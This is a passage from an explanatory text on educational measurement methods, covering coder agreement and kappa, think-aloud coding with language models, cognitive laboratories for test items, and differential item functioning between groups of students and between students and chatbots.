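Here po is the observed agreement and pe is the agreement expected by chance. *Beyond kappa*, an article on measures of agreement, explains that pe is how often the coders would match if they chose codes independently, with each coder using every code as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

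Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 segments shows a student checking an answer, which is rare:

| | Coder B: checking | Coder B: not checking |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: checking** | 2 | 5 |
| **Coder A: not checking** | 5 | 88 |

They agree on 90 segments, so po is 0.90. Each coder uses "checking" for 7% of segments and "not checking" for 93%, so pe is (0.07 × 0.07) + (0.93 × 0.93), or about 0.87. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23. If each coder used the two codes equally often, pe would be 0.50, and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

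The low figure points to a real problem, because the coders agreed on only two of the 12 segments in which at least one of them saw checking. If each had marked five segments, with none in common, they would still have agreed on 90% of all segments, but kappa would have been slightly below zero. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a case of this kind.

Some statisticians think kappa understates reliability. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* reports two of their objections: coders may agree on the common code because they recognise it correctly, and kappa's model of chance assumes they are always guessing. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) gives an extreme example. Three experts reviewed a language model's coding of 25 reasoning traces and agreed with one another 92.6% of the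 time, but kappa was only 0.067 because they judged nearly everything correct. The paper favours an adjusted kappa that corrects for one code being more common.

With two codes, that adjusted figure is twice the percentage agreement minus one. It would be 0.80 for the coders above, even though they could hardly ever agree on what counted as checking, so it is reassuring only if the rare code doesn't matter. It is more useful to publish the full table, or a separate kappa for each code, as *Measuring agreement among several raters* advises. Zhang and colleagues reported a kappa for each code, ranging from 0.77 to 1.00. The 1.00 was for realising errors, which made up 7% of all utterances. If this code was equally common among the 162 utterances that both coders labelled, its kappa rests on about 11 cases.

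### Agreement about boundaries

Kappa also assumes that both coders labelled the same segments. Suppose coder A divides Ben's report into the five ideas described earlier. Coder B combines "I could take away the seven" with "Or I just try them", but separates "Five gives twenty-two" from "So it's five". Only two of coder B's five segments, the reading and the test of 3, match coder A's. The coders agree on the codes for those two, but coder B may have labelled the combined segment "trying options" and so left the algebra unrecorded.

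A separate check would compare the coders' decisions at the six places between clauses where they could have made a cut. The two coders agree on four, or 67%, with a kappa of only 0.25. *Segmenting the Data*, a guide to verbal data analysis, recommends segmenting the whole data set before coding any, using rules that don't require judgement. Cutting at clauses nearly meets this recommendation. Deciding where an idea ends usually takes judgement, so researchers who segment by idea have more reason to report agreement on boundaries.

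### Why agreement isn't validity

Agreement between coders makes an analysis more credible, as Leighton and Lehman teach, but only as evidence that the coders read the transcript in the same way. Hammer and Berland give the example that people asked to code an oval as either a circle or a square will reliably choose the circle, though nobody thinks the oval is one. In Berland's own research, coders agreed on 75% to 85% of cases and the counts suggested an interesting finding, but she couldn't see it in the videos.

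Agreement between coders can't reveal a false report either. If Ben says he used algebra but actually tried the answer options, every coder will label his words "algebra" and they will agree perfectly. Hammer and Berland therefore want researchers to treat codes as claims about the data, and to publish enough of the transcripts, including borderline cases, for readers to judge those claims.

### Coding speech automatically

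Waterman and Newell proposed automatic coding in 1971, but the software of the time was not good enough. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used language models to code what they believe is the largest think-aloud experiment ever run. They had 640 people think aloud online while playing the Game of 24, in which players make 24 from four numbers using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Each person had ten problems and up to three minutes for each. Software reminded players to talk when they went quiet.

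Whisper transcribed the recordings, and the researchers removed 1,240 of the 6,400 trials (19%) because they contained nothing relevant. This suggests that a reminder on a screen is a weak substitute for an interviewer. After other exclusions, 4,947 trials from 541 people remained.

A language model turned each transcript into a search graph, a diagram of the positions a player had considered, instead of labelling each statement. Each point is a set of available numbers, and each line is an operation. If a player starts with 2, 4, 6 and 8 and says "eight times six is forty-eight", a line runs from {2, 4, 6, 8} to {2, 4, 48}. "Four minus two is two" leads to {2, 48}, and dividing 48 by 2 gives 24. If the player asks "Can I make 12?", the graph records a subgoal, with a line running backwards from 24.

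The researchers gave the model ten transcripts they had coded themselves, and it then wrote a short program to build each graph. Another program checked each graph for wrong arithmetic and for numbers the player didn't have, and returned faulty graphs for correction up to five times. This check can't detect that a graph leaves out something the player said if its arithmetic is correct.

To test accuracy, two of the researchers coded 50 random trials by hand. They measured agreement by counting the changes needed to turn one coder's graph into another's, relative to the size of the graphs. All seven language models agreed with the humans less than the humans agreed with each other, although the results for the best three overlapped considerably with human agreement. Coding the 50 trials by hand took over eight hours, so the full set would have taken about 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the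 model they chose, coded the full set in under two hours for $74.

That trade-off is worthwhile for studying broad patterns. However, the check covered only about 1% of the trials, and the coders were not blind to the players' submitted answers, which the models were also given.

Players solved 59% of the problems that didn't require division but only 20% of those that did. In the graphs for the failed division problems, 47% of players never tried dividing. This suggests that many failed because they never considered dividing, though some may have considered it without saying so.

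The result for subgoals is less secure. Players solved 65% of problems when they set one subgoal and 53% when they set none. When Wurgaft and colleagues used graphs from two other language models, this pattern was weaker or not statistically significant. Those models made more errors, so Claude's graphs may well be the most trustworthy, but the finding depends on which model did the coding.

The experiment also included 60 people who played in silence. They solved 53% of their problems, while people thinking aloud solved 49% of the same ones. The difference was not quite statistically significant, and the same problems tended to be hard for both groups.

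### What speech added to people's choices

Verbal reports can also help researchers choose between theories that predict the same behaviour. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (Xie, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026), 72 people thought aloud before making 19 choices between gambles. A language model then wrote small programs that might explain each person's choices, keeping the best and trying to improve on it. In one condition it saw only the choices, and in the other it also saw what the person had said. The researchers tested the programs on ten choices the language model had not seen.

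Adding speech to the choice data improved the fit for 59.7% of people, and the average improvement was statistically significant. Adding speech also changed the kind of explanation for 69.4%. With choices alone, the best program often calculated a value for each gamble and compared the two directly. With speech, it more often transformed and combined the gains, losses and probabilities within each gamble before any comparison.

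The better predictions are modest evidence that the speech contained information missing from the choices. The change in explanations is harder to interpret, because two separate searches based on the same choices might also have produced different kinds of program, and Xie and colleagues don't make that comparison. A better prediction also doesn't prove that a person made the calculation in the program.

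### Using the same codes for reasoning traces

Researchers now apply coding schemes made for people to the reasoning traces of language models. One popular scheme comes from Alan Schoenfeld, who studied hundreds of hours of recordings of people thinking aloud about mathematics. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025) uses it to sort sentences into seven codes: read, analyse, plan, implement, explore, verify and monitor. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) adds an eighth, for stating the answer, and applies the scheme to 410,991 sentences from 15 models. GPT-5 did the coding, and its codes matched people's on 86% of the 7,067 sentences that people had also coded (kappa = 0.83). Other researchers use coded traces to predict how hard an item will be for people.

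The results depend on which part of a model's output is coded. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) applied the same scheme to the reasoning traces and the final written solutions. Evaluation made up 18.8% of the steps in the traces but 5.4% in the solutions. Someone who coded only the solutions would conclude that the models rarely evaluated their work.

Coded transcripts are also hard to compare between people and language models. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) coded 1,346 human think-alouds and 450 model traces on the same 30 problems for 28 features of reasoning. After adjusting for length, they found 25 of the features more often in the models' traces. They caution that people leave practised steps unsaid, which could explain part of the gap.

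Using a coding scheme designed for people on models assumes that each code indicates the same process in both. High agreement between coders doesn't test this assumption. When Anna says "let me check that", she is probably about to check. A model may write the same words because they often appear at that point in a solution. To test the "verify" code, a researcher could again change a number in the model's working. If the model seldom catches the error in the sentences coded "verify", the code describes only the model's wording.

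## How do cognitive laboratories shape large-scale tests?

Test developers use cognitive laboratories to find faults in draft items before large numbers of students take them. Suppose developers watch eight students, one at a time, solve the multiple-choice item 3x + 7 = 22. Two students read 3x as a number in the thirties, and another, Ben, tries each answer option in the equation. The developers could prevent the misreading by writing "3 × x", unless they want to measure whether students know the notation. If they don't want students to use Ben's method, they could remove the options and have students type the answer.

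### Where the laboratory comes in test development

Developers usually hold cognitive laboratories after drafting the items and before a field test, which uses a larger sample to measure how hard each item is. Changes are easier to make at this stage. If developers reword an item after the field test, they need to test it again, because its statistics apply to the old wording.

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the US government's survey of what schoolchildren know, tries out items in several ways. For digital items, it has mostly used rough mock-ups in early sessions called playtesting, and has held cognitive interviews once a draft runs on a computer. In larger tryouts, it has given an item to 50 to several hundred students to see how long it takes or to compare two versions. The National Assessment Governing Board (2021), which provides the content frameworks, describes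 both interviews and classroom tryouts as routine.

Far fewer students see each item in a laboratory. Horizon Research, which developed a set of science items, says on its page *Cognitive Interviews* that it typically held three or more interviews per item and interviewed more people after substantial revisions. The Friday Institute's *Innovative Assessments* (2021) covers 12 sessions in North Carolina on new item formats, such as drag and drop. The students came from three grades, and only three were in third grade. *KASA Technical Report* recommends changes to questionnaire items, and the five fourth-graders in its sample all attended the same school.

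Large programmes can't easily interview students about every item. According to the National Academies, writers had produced more than 3,000 items by July 1998 for the Voluntary National Tests, proposed US tests in reading and mathematics. If eight students saw each item and a session covered 12 items, the developers would need 2,000 sessions. It is more practical to study a few examples of each type of item and apply the lessons to the rest.

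Some developers interview test-takers before writing any items. Ketterlin-Geller, Haider and McMurrer (2024), in *Using Evidence from Task-Based Interviews for Development and Validation of Classroom Assessments*, describe a mathematics test for children in kindergarten to second grade. They first held 64 interviews with 32 children to find out how children that age understand relations between numbers, which helped them define the construct. They then held 106 think-alouds with 14 children to check whether prototype items called on that understanding. This was a classroom test, but a large programme could do the same for a poorly defined construct.

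### Three methods under one name

Arieli-Attali, Katz and Cayton-Hodges (2023), in *The Many Faces of Cognitive Labs in Educational Measurement*, trace cognitive laboratories to three sources. The uninterrupted think-aloud came from research on problem solving in experimental psychology and early artificial intelligence. Survey researchers added questions about what people took an item to mean. Software designers added usability testing, in which they watch someone use a program and ask about its features. If students take the algebra item on a tablet, a think-aloud may show whether Anna subtracts 7, an interviewer's questions whether she understands "3x", and a usability test whether she can find the minus sign.

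Developers are often tempted to do all three at once, but Arieli-Attali and colleagues advise against it because questions about the screen can change how a student solves the problem. They cite a 2011 study in which Dolan and colleagues tested new computer-based items. Students thought aloud without interruption and were asked about usability only afterwards. Even so, the items' unusual features kept attracting their attention, and they explored the interface more than they would have in a real test. Arieli-Attali and colleagues attribute this to the combination of purposes, but the novelty of the items could have had the same effect without any usability questions.

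Leighton distinguishes interviews about problem solving from interviews about comprehension. The subtitle of her 2021 commentary, *Rethinking Think-Alouds*, calls the collection of response-process data "often-problematic". She is concerned that researchers collect verbal reports under conditions that don't support their claims about how people solve problems. For example, an interviewer who asks a test-taker to justify each step can't assume that the test-taker would have taken the same steps alone.

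Flexible questioning can be defended on the grounds that developers who want to repair an item don't always need to know how a student would have solved it alone. If a student says she thought 3x meant "thirty-something", the developers have learned about a possible misreading, even if their question interrupted her work. Arieli-Attali and colleagues add that questions reveal comprehension and usability problems better than silent observation does. This seems right for drafts, although Conrad and Blair's experiment showed that freer probing also produces more false alarms. Leighton's criticism applies when developers later present the same interviews as evidence that students reasoned as intended.

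### Two testing programmes

The Smarter Balanced Assessment Consortium, a group of US states, used cognitive laboratories while designing its computer-based tests of mathematics and English. Gewertz (2012) reports in *Test Designers Seek Help of Students, One at a Time* that the consortium planned 945 sessions in about a dozen states to answer 20 questions about item design. It recruited through school districts, churches and online advertisements, and sought students with disabilities and students still learning English. Each student received a $50 gift card for a 90-minute session.

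One question was how to help students who are learning English. Gewertz watched Andrea, a 12-year-old from Ecuador, work on problems in which she could click certain words to see a Spanish translation. She didn't click "tile", but told the interviewer afterwards that she hadn't understood "tiles". Her clicks alone would have suggested that she knew the word. In another problem, about the cost of a sidewalk, she clicked "fee", "charge" and "Prospect Road", none of which had a translation.

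The researchers considered adding translations, removing the street name and asking teachers to introduce the feature before the test, but planned to see several dozen more students before deciding. They had deliberately used items that had not gone through the usual review for bias and distracting content, so reviewers might have caught some of these faults without a laboratory.

Andrea's 15-year-old sister, Melanny, compared a tablet's on-screen keyboard with a mechanical one. She said she had no preference, but chose the mechanical keyboard when the interviewer asked which she would pick if she had to. Pressing her for an answer could have produced an opinion she didn't hold, but her behaviour supports her choice. She had already picked the mechanical keyboard for her last writing task, and had typed on it with both hands but used only one on the screen.

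Smarter Balanced's *Research* describes the laboratories as 14 small think-aloud studies and dates them to fall 2013, though Gewertz watched sessions in December 2012. Smarter Balanced's *Appendix B* says that small trials of new item types, including the laboratories, informed possible revisions to the item specifications and style guides. Because item writers follow these documents, a lesson from one sidewalk problem could affect hundreds of later items.

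NAEP has used laboratories in a similar way. *NAEP Accessible Reading Cog Lab Items* describes a plan to try out standard reading items first, use the results to refine guidelines for making items accessible, and have experts write new items from those guidelines. Students would then work on both the standard and the new items in further sessions.

NAEP researchers have also studied tasks after a pilot test. The American Institutes for Research's *Effects of Visual Representations and Associated Interactive Features on Student Performance* describes sessions in which 31 eighth-graders worked on five interactive science tasks from a 2015 pilot. The protocol, in the National Center for Education Statistics' *Cognitive Interview Study of the Effects of Visual Representations on Student Performance* (2016), includes a retrospective think-aloud. Sessions held after a pilot can still help developers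 interpret its results and design later tasks.

### Do the items call for the intended thinking?

The College Board wanted to show that digital items on the SAT, its test for college applicants, can elicit complex thinking, because the US Department of Education requires such evidence when states use the SAT to hold schools accountable. In *The Cognitively Complex Thinking Required by Select Digital SAT Suite Questions* (Patterson, Carling and colleagues, 2024), 26 students thought aloud while working on 20 reading and writing items, and another 23 did so on 20 mathematics items. All the items came from existing pools, so the study checked finished items rather than helping to revise drafts.

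For each mathematics item, College Board experts listed the behaviours they expected, such as writing an equation. They judged that an item worked as intended if no more than five students answered it correctly without showing any of these behaviours. For reading and writing items, students had to show every behaviour on the list. All 20 reading and writing items and 17 of the 20 mathematics items met the standard.

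The standard is lenient for hard items. If only five students answer correctly, the difference can't exceed five, even if all of them guessed. Patterson and colleagues acknowledge that a low figure may still be a concern when few students succeed. An item about a sphere inside a cube passed easily, although three of the 12 students who answered it correctly showed none of the expected behaviours.

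The clearest failure was an item about a right triangle with two equal sides. The triangle's perimeter was 94 + 94√2 inches, and students had to choose the length of one of the equal sides from 47, 47√2, 94 and 94√2. The experts expected students to write an equation for the perimeter or use the known ratio of the sides. Thirteen of the 23 students chose the correct answer, 47√2, but only two of them showed either behaviour. Most students saw that 94 and 94√2 were too large and reasoned that the answer should contain a square root because the perimeter did.

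Patterson and colleagues conclude that the item still elicited aspects of complex mathematical reasoning. That is fair, since ruling out options takes some thought. But a teacher who sees a correct answer would probably infer that the student knows how the sides of such a triangle are related, and the sessions gave little evidence of this knowledge for 11 of the 13 students. The College Board's claim is also easy to satisfy, because an item is "capable of eliciting" complex thinking if it does so in some students. A claim about what most correct answers mean would require much stronger evidence.

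In 2000 Katz, Bennett and Berger investigated why parallel SAT mathematics items differed in difficulty depending on whether students chose an answer or produced their own. They suspected that the two formats led students to use different strategies. Arieli-Attali and colleagues, who include Katz, report that the think-alouds refuted this explanation. Differences in how students understood the problem appeared to account for the effects of format on both strategy and difficulty. If fewer students solve 3x + 7 = 22 when the options are removed, a developer therefore shouldn't assume that the drop occurs because students can no longer try each option in the equation.

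Wording can also lead students away from the intended thinking. Ferrara and colleagues compared the thinking that developers of a state science test intended for 20 items with what students did. According to Arieli-Attali and colleagues, two items did not match the intended thinking and 11 matched it only partly. The researchers traced some of the mismatches to seemingly simple words and phrases that the developers had not expected to cause trouble.

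For reading tests, the concern is that students may treat a passage as a place to look for answers. In 2006, Rupp, Ferne and Choi analyzed interviews with ten adult non-native speakers of English who had answered multiple-choice questions from a Canadian language test. The readers treated the questions more as problems to solve than as a check on their comprehension. Rupp and colleagues concluded that such questions lead people to read very differently from how they read outside a test. A more direct way to examine this difference is to give the same people a test task and a comparable everyday task.

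### Comparing a test with more realistic tasks

Snow and Katz (2010), in *Using Cognitive Interviews and Student Response Processes to Validate an Interpretive Argument*, made such a comparison for iSkills, a computer-based test of how well college students find and use digital information. They gave 88 undergraduates four short iSkills tasks on judging sources and three longer tasks modelled on college assignments. In one longer task, students picked two of four websites for a presentation on the number pi and explained their choices in writing.

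Scores on the two sets of tasks correlated at only 0.19. Both sets were short and rather unreliable, and correcting for this raised the correlation to 0.40, which Snow and Katz call weak to moderate. Even that may overstate the relationship, because with 88 students an observed correlation of 0.19 is compatible with a true value of about zero, and the correction doesn't remove this uncertainty.

Interviews with 11 of the 88 students suggested some reasons why the correlation was low. The article describes two students in detail, whom it calls Sally and Kim. Both did well on an iSkills task that listed criteria for judging websites, such as whether the author was an authority. Kim paid little attention to the scenario, because on a test "usually the scenario doesn't matter a whole lot", and chose her answers largely by elimination. On another iSkills task, which gave no criteria, she got only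 two of five answers right.

Snow and Katz suggest including more tasks that don't list the criteria, so that good test-taking strategies give students less of an advantage. They argue that people can't choose by elimination when they evaluate sources in real life. But Kim also used elimination in the more realistic task, where she chose websites about pi, and said so in her written answer. That task still offered only four sources, so her method doesn't clearly separate it from the test. She did get a low mark on it, because the scorers looked at her reasons as well as her choices.

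The interviews also revealed a simpler fault in one iSkills task, where neither Sally nor Kim understood the purpose of the checkboxes beside the sources. Sally still got every answer right, so her score did not reflect the problem. She thought she was confused because earlier tasks had led her to expect checkboxes to work differently.

### What a small sample can support

One clear case is enough to show that a student can reach the answer in a way the developers didn't intend. If Ben says "three gives sixteen, too small" before anyone has mentioned the options, the developers know that a student can solve the item by trying the options, but not how many students would do so.

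A small laboratory can easily miss such a route. If 10% of students would use Ben's method and the developers interview eight students chosen at random, the chance that none of them uses it is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The developers would need to interview 29 students to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. As with Blair and Conrad's wording problems, the chance of missing it is higher if interviews don't always reveal it.

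Developers who find the route still don't know how common it is. If one of the eight students uses Ben's method, the best estimate is 12.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from less than 1% to about 53%. The estimate for the SAT triangle item is also imprecise, despite the larger sample. Eleven of the 23 students (48%) answered correctly without showing an expected behaviour, which gives an interval of roughly 29% to 67%. Even this interval assumes that the students were a random sample, though they were volunteers, and that those who didn't mention a step hadn't taken it.

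The people who analyse the sessions can introduce bias that a larger sample wouldn't remove. Ketterlin-Geller and colleagues warn that developers who leave too little time for analysis may see what they expect. The College Board's own experts defined the expected behaviours and coded the transcripts. Outside coders who didn't know whether each answer was correct would have made the results more convincing.

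How much precision developers need depends on the decision. They can replace a word after it confuses one student. But before dropping an item type or claiming that correct answers show knowledge of geometry, they need to know how many students reach the answer another way.

Results from a laboratory can suggest an experiment that answers this question. For the triangle item, the College Board could put a square root in all four options, so that students could no longer choose 47√2 by looking for a square root. It could then randomly assign 200 students to the old version and 200 to the new one. The standard error of the difference in success rates would be about five percentage points, so a success rate 15 points lower on the new version would be good evidence that the old options had helped many students.

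## Can interviews explain why an item favours one group?

Interviews can show that two groups understand an item differently, but they rarely show that this made the item easier for one group. The question arises when an item has differential item functioning (DIF), which means that people from two groups who have the same level of the construct differ in their chances of answering correctly or, on a questionnaire, of choosing a given response.

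An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when students with the same overall score do better on it in one group than in another. Group averages can differ without DIF. Suppose 300 fluent English speakers and 300 students still learning English take an algebra test that includes 3x + 7 = 22. There are 200 high scorers among the fluent students and 120 among the learners. In both groups, 80% of high scorers and 40% of low scorers solve the equation. Overall, 67% of the fluent students and 56% of the learners solve it, but the item shows no DIF because students with the same overall score do equally well in either group.

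*Gender Fairness within the Force Concept Inventory* reports that women generally did worse than men on this physics test before taking the course. But a 2017 analysis that matched students by total score found only one item with large DIF and four with small to moderate DIF.

### Calculating the odds ratio

Now suppose the developers turn the equation into a story in which three tickets and a $7 booking fee cost $22. They group students by their scores on the rest of the test:

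| Score on other items | Fluent, right | Fluent, wrong | Learners, right | Learners, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 60 | 45 | 135 |
| High | 160 | 40 | 80 | 40 |

Among low scorers, the fluent students' odds of being right are 40 to 60 and the learners' are 45 to 135. The first odds are twice the second. The odds ratio among high scorers is also 2. The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the score groups into one ratio, where n is the number of students in a score group:

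α = Σ(fluent right × learners wrong ÷ n) / Σ(fluent wrong × learners right ÷ n)

Here α = (5,400/280 + 6,400/320) / (2,700/280 + 3,200/320) = 2. A ratio of 1 would mean no DIF. Without matching, the ratio would be 2.8, because more of the fluent students are high scorers. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) follows guidelines from the testing organisation ETS and calls a ratio of 1.5 moderate and 2 large.

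The method can miss an item that favours one group among low scorers and the other among high scorers, but logistic regression can detect it. Neither method works if every item is unfair to the learners, because their total scores will also be too low. The textbook chapter *Differential Item Functioning* calls this the fundamental problem with matching people on the test itself.

A ratio of 2 also doesn't identify the cause. The learners may not know the phrase "booking fee", or they may have had less practice with word problems. Whether either cause is bias depends on the construct. If the test is meant to measure skill in solving equations, an unfamiliar phrase is an irrelevant obstacle. But if it is also meant to measure skill with word problems, a group with less practice may really have less of that skill.

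Much DIF may be of this second kind. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, trained language models to predict DIF from the text of 42,180 items in state tests of English and mathematics. Many of the words associated with DIF came from minor topics that the test developers deliberately included. Maeda and Lu suggest this is why expert reviews of flagged items are so often inconclusive. Reviewers at the testing company ACT find a reason for bias in almost none of the flagged items they examine, according to ACT's *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*.

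### Asking both groups what an item means

Some researchers therefore combine statistics with interviews. They flag items, ask experts for possible causes, interview members of both groups and compare what they say.

Padilla, Benítez Baena and colleagues (2011), in *Cognitive interviewing evidence on DIF in Polytomous Items of the Student Questionnaire*, applied this design to questions about attitudes to science in PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds. They compared 4,902 American students with two random samples of 4,900 Spanish students. Fourteen of the 38 items had medium or large DIF by both statistical methods they used, and eight of these had large DIF by both. Eleven experts then looked for differences between the English and Spanish versions. Finally, interviewers questioned 20 students in the Chicago area and 24 in Granada after they had completed the questionnaire.

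One item with large DIF was "I am interested in learning about broad science". All 20 American students took this to mean interest in the subject. Ten of the Spanish students said it meant that learning science would be good for them, for example because they planned to take a science degree. The Spanish verb *interesar* can have both meanings. If nationality were unrelated to this reading, the chance that all ten students who gave it would be Spanish would be less than one in a thousand.

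This is good evidence that the groups understood the item differently, but weaker evidence that the difference caused the DIF. If it did, Spanish students should agree with the item more readily than American students who enjoy science equally. Testing that requires comparing matched interviewees, which Padilla and colleagues were still doing when they presented the paper. Benítez and Padilla (2014) later concluded in *Analysis of Nonequivalent Assessments Across Different Linguistic Groups* that differences in interpretation could be connected with the DIF. In *Using Mixed Methods to Interpret Differential Item Functioning*, Benítez Baena, Padilla García and colleagues (2016) combined the statistics with expert opinion instead, and the experts also pointed to differences in interpretation as possible causes.

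Think-alouds can help check such opinions. In 2010 Ercikan, Arim and colleagues studied 20 flagged items from the English and French versions of a Canadian national assessment. Experts had proposed causes for the DIF, and students' think-alouds supported these for 10 of the 20 items. The other explanations may still be right, since a student may struggle with a word without mentioning it.

### Why a plausible explanation isn't enough

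Reviewers can easily find an explanation for DIF in an already flagged item. Suppose a reviewer notices five differences between the English and French versions, each independently as likely to help the French-speaking students as to hurt them. The chance that at least one points in the same direction as the DIF is 97% (1 − 0.5⁵).

A flaw in an item can be a misleading guide to which group the item favours. In *Equivalence of Achievement Tests in English and French*, Jie Lin (2006) studied Alberta tests that a team had written in both languages at once. The French version of one mathematics item referred students to diagrams "below" when they were above, yet the item favoured the French group more than any other mathematics item did. If it had favoured the English-speaking students, the misprint would have seemed an obvious explanation.

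Researchers can also find apparent explanations for DIF in items that show none. Some English-speaking teachers told Lin that they hadn't yet covered the content of certain mathematics items, but eight of those items showed no DIF. In the PISA study, 20 of the 24 Spanish students (83%) and 13 of the 20 Americans (65%) mentioned school subjects when discussing an item without DIF. Padilla and colleagues reasonably treated the two groups' interpretations as similar. If the item had been flagged for DIF, someone could have used the same difference to explain why.

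Roth, Oliveri and colleagues (2013) tested this directly in *Investigating Linguistic Sources of Differential Item Functioning*. They had three experienced experts think aloud while comparing the English and French versions of 40 items, half of which had DIF. The experts agreed with one another a good deal but couldn't consistently tell which items had DIF.

The choice of interviewees causes further problems. In Lin's study, the French group consisted mainly of immersion students, who spoke English as their first language but studied many subjects in French. Schools helped choose highly verbal students, who may be the least likely to have trouble with a word. If one group is also better at the subject, a difference in ability can look like a difference in interpretation.

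Lin included nine unflagged items that resembled the flagged ones in difficulty, topic and format. Interviews with about 64 students revealed no translation fault that explained DIF in any of the 22 flagged items. Lin attributed DIF in nine of them to the immersion students' weaker French, which made some key words unfamiliar and some texts difficult. This may be right, but weaker French can't explain why the immersion students did better than expected on nine of the 22.

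### Testing an explanation

A better study would include as many unflagged items as flagged ones, hide from the interviewers and coders which were which, and match interviewees on their total scores. Before the interviews, the researchers would write down what they expected each group to misunderstand. If they found as many apparent causes in the unflagged items as in the flagged ones, they would know not to trust their explanations of the flagged items.

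They would still need to revise the item and test it again. In the ticket example, they could change "booking fee" to "extra charge" and randomly assign students to the old or new wording. If the phrase caused the DIF, the odds ratio should fall from 2 towards 1. This experiment needs many more people than the interviews. With 300 students in each group, an odds ratio of 2 has a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4 to 2.9, so a much smaller experiment could easily miss the improvement.

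### Using recorded actions to reduce DIF

Developers often discard items with DIF, which wastes the work that went into them. Discarding them also may not narrow the gap between groups, because items that favour opposite groups can cancel each other out (Columbia Public Health, *Differential Item Functioning*). In *Reducing Differential Item Functioning via Process Data*, Chen, Zhang and Liu (2025) tried to keep such items by adjusting for how people worked on them.

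Chen and colleagues used records of clicks, typing and other actions by 8,398 adults from 17 countries on 13 computer-based items. The items came from PIAAC, an international survey of adult skills, and measured problem solving with digital technology. When the researchers compared people over and under about 47, 12 of the 13 items showed differential item functioning (DIF).

Their method assumes that a second trait, which the item isn't meant to measure, also affects the answer:

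log-odds of a correct answer = d + a₀θ + a₁η + λZ

Here θ is the ability the test is meant to measure, η is the second trait and Z is the person's age group. The number d reflects how easy the item is, and a₀ and a₁ show how strongly each trait affects the answer. Any DIF that remains appears in λ. The method has three steps:

1. A program summarises each person's actions on the item as 100 numbers.
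2. It combines these numbers into an estimate of η, choosing the weights so that adding age group to the model improves its predictions as little as possible.
3. It removes age group from the model and estimates each person's ability again, using their answers and η.

In one item, people sorted email replies to a party invitation into folders. The estimate of η was related to whether they dragged and dropped the emails. Of those who did, 74% got the item right, compared with 26% of those who didn't. Chen and colleagues suggest that older people may be less used to dragging, or find it harder because of the small text and closely spaced folders. Researchers could test this by randomly giving some people larger text or a "move" button.

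It is also unclear whether the adjustment removes bias or part of the construct. PIAAC defines the skill as using digital technology to find information, communicate and carry out practical tasks, so moving an email might well be part of it. For some items, a person's actions almost determine whether the answer is right, so the answer may add hardly any information to a model that already includes those actions. On an item about buying a photography book, the adjustment for age removed the DIF but cut the information about ability from 0.507 to 0.007, making the item nearly useless for measuring ability.

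### DIF between people and language models

Zeinfeld and colleagues looked for DIF between students and six chatbots. On a 22-item chemistry test, the 931 students averaged about 71% and the chatbots about 76%. Logistic regression flagged four items as easier for chatbots than for students with similar scores, and six as harder. (The Mantel-Haenszel results give the opposite direction for all ten, but this looks like a labelling error. One item they list as harder for chatbots was one that chatbots got right 98% of the time and students 48%.)

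The researchers also ran a check that interview studies could copy. They replaced the chatbots with randomly chosen people 50 times and counted how often the methods still flagged items. Logistic regression never flagged an item on the second test, a university entrance exam. On the chemistry test, it repeatedly flagged three items, all poorly related to the rest of the test.

Two chemistry experts then proposed reasons for the real differences. On one item, chatbots scored 37% and students 78%. The experts thought the chatbots had missed what the phrase "the volumes were measured under the same conditions" implied, but also that they might have carried over an error from the previous item. The experts saw which items had been flagged and in which direction, and they didn't examine unflagged items for comparison. Many explanations of DIF between groups of people share these weaknesses.

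Matching is also harder to justify. The 120 answer sheets came from six chatbots that each took the test 20 times, so they are not equivalent to answers from 120 different people. The total score must also mean the same thing for both groups, a condition called measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that comparisons between people and models are not valid without it.

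Personality questionnaires often fail this condition. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a study by Dorner and colleagues in which models tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites, for example that they are talkative and that they are quiet. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared people with models that used information about those people to answer as them. In three of its comparisons, 61% to 73% of the 44 items were related to the trait more strongly or more weakly in the models' answers than in the people's.

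Researchers can ask a model how it understood an item, but its answer is no more reliable than its other reports about itself. Instead of interviewing the model, they can run an experiment in which they change one word of the item, run both versions many times and see whether the model's answers change. This would be especially useful for translated tests. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that when models took a mathematics benchmark in ten languages, an average of 48% of the items had DIF relative to English.

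*Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) describes a physics item that would suit such an experiment. The original Italian phrase means roughly "fixed to the body", but the English translation used "comoving", which physicists associate with relativity. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got the English version wrong in 97% of its attempts, although 87% of students get the item right. Researchers could give the model and a group of English-speaking students two versions of the item, one with "comoving" and one with "moving with the body". If the new wording helped the model much more than the students, that would be strong evidence that the word caused much of the gap.

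## What do response times reveal?

Response times can show that a test-taker answered too quickly to have worked on an item. They show much less about how someone who did work on it reached the answer. Computer-based tests record how long each answer takes, so researchers can look for guessing among thousands of people instead of the few dozen they could interview.

### Why very fast answers look like guesses

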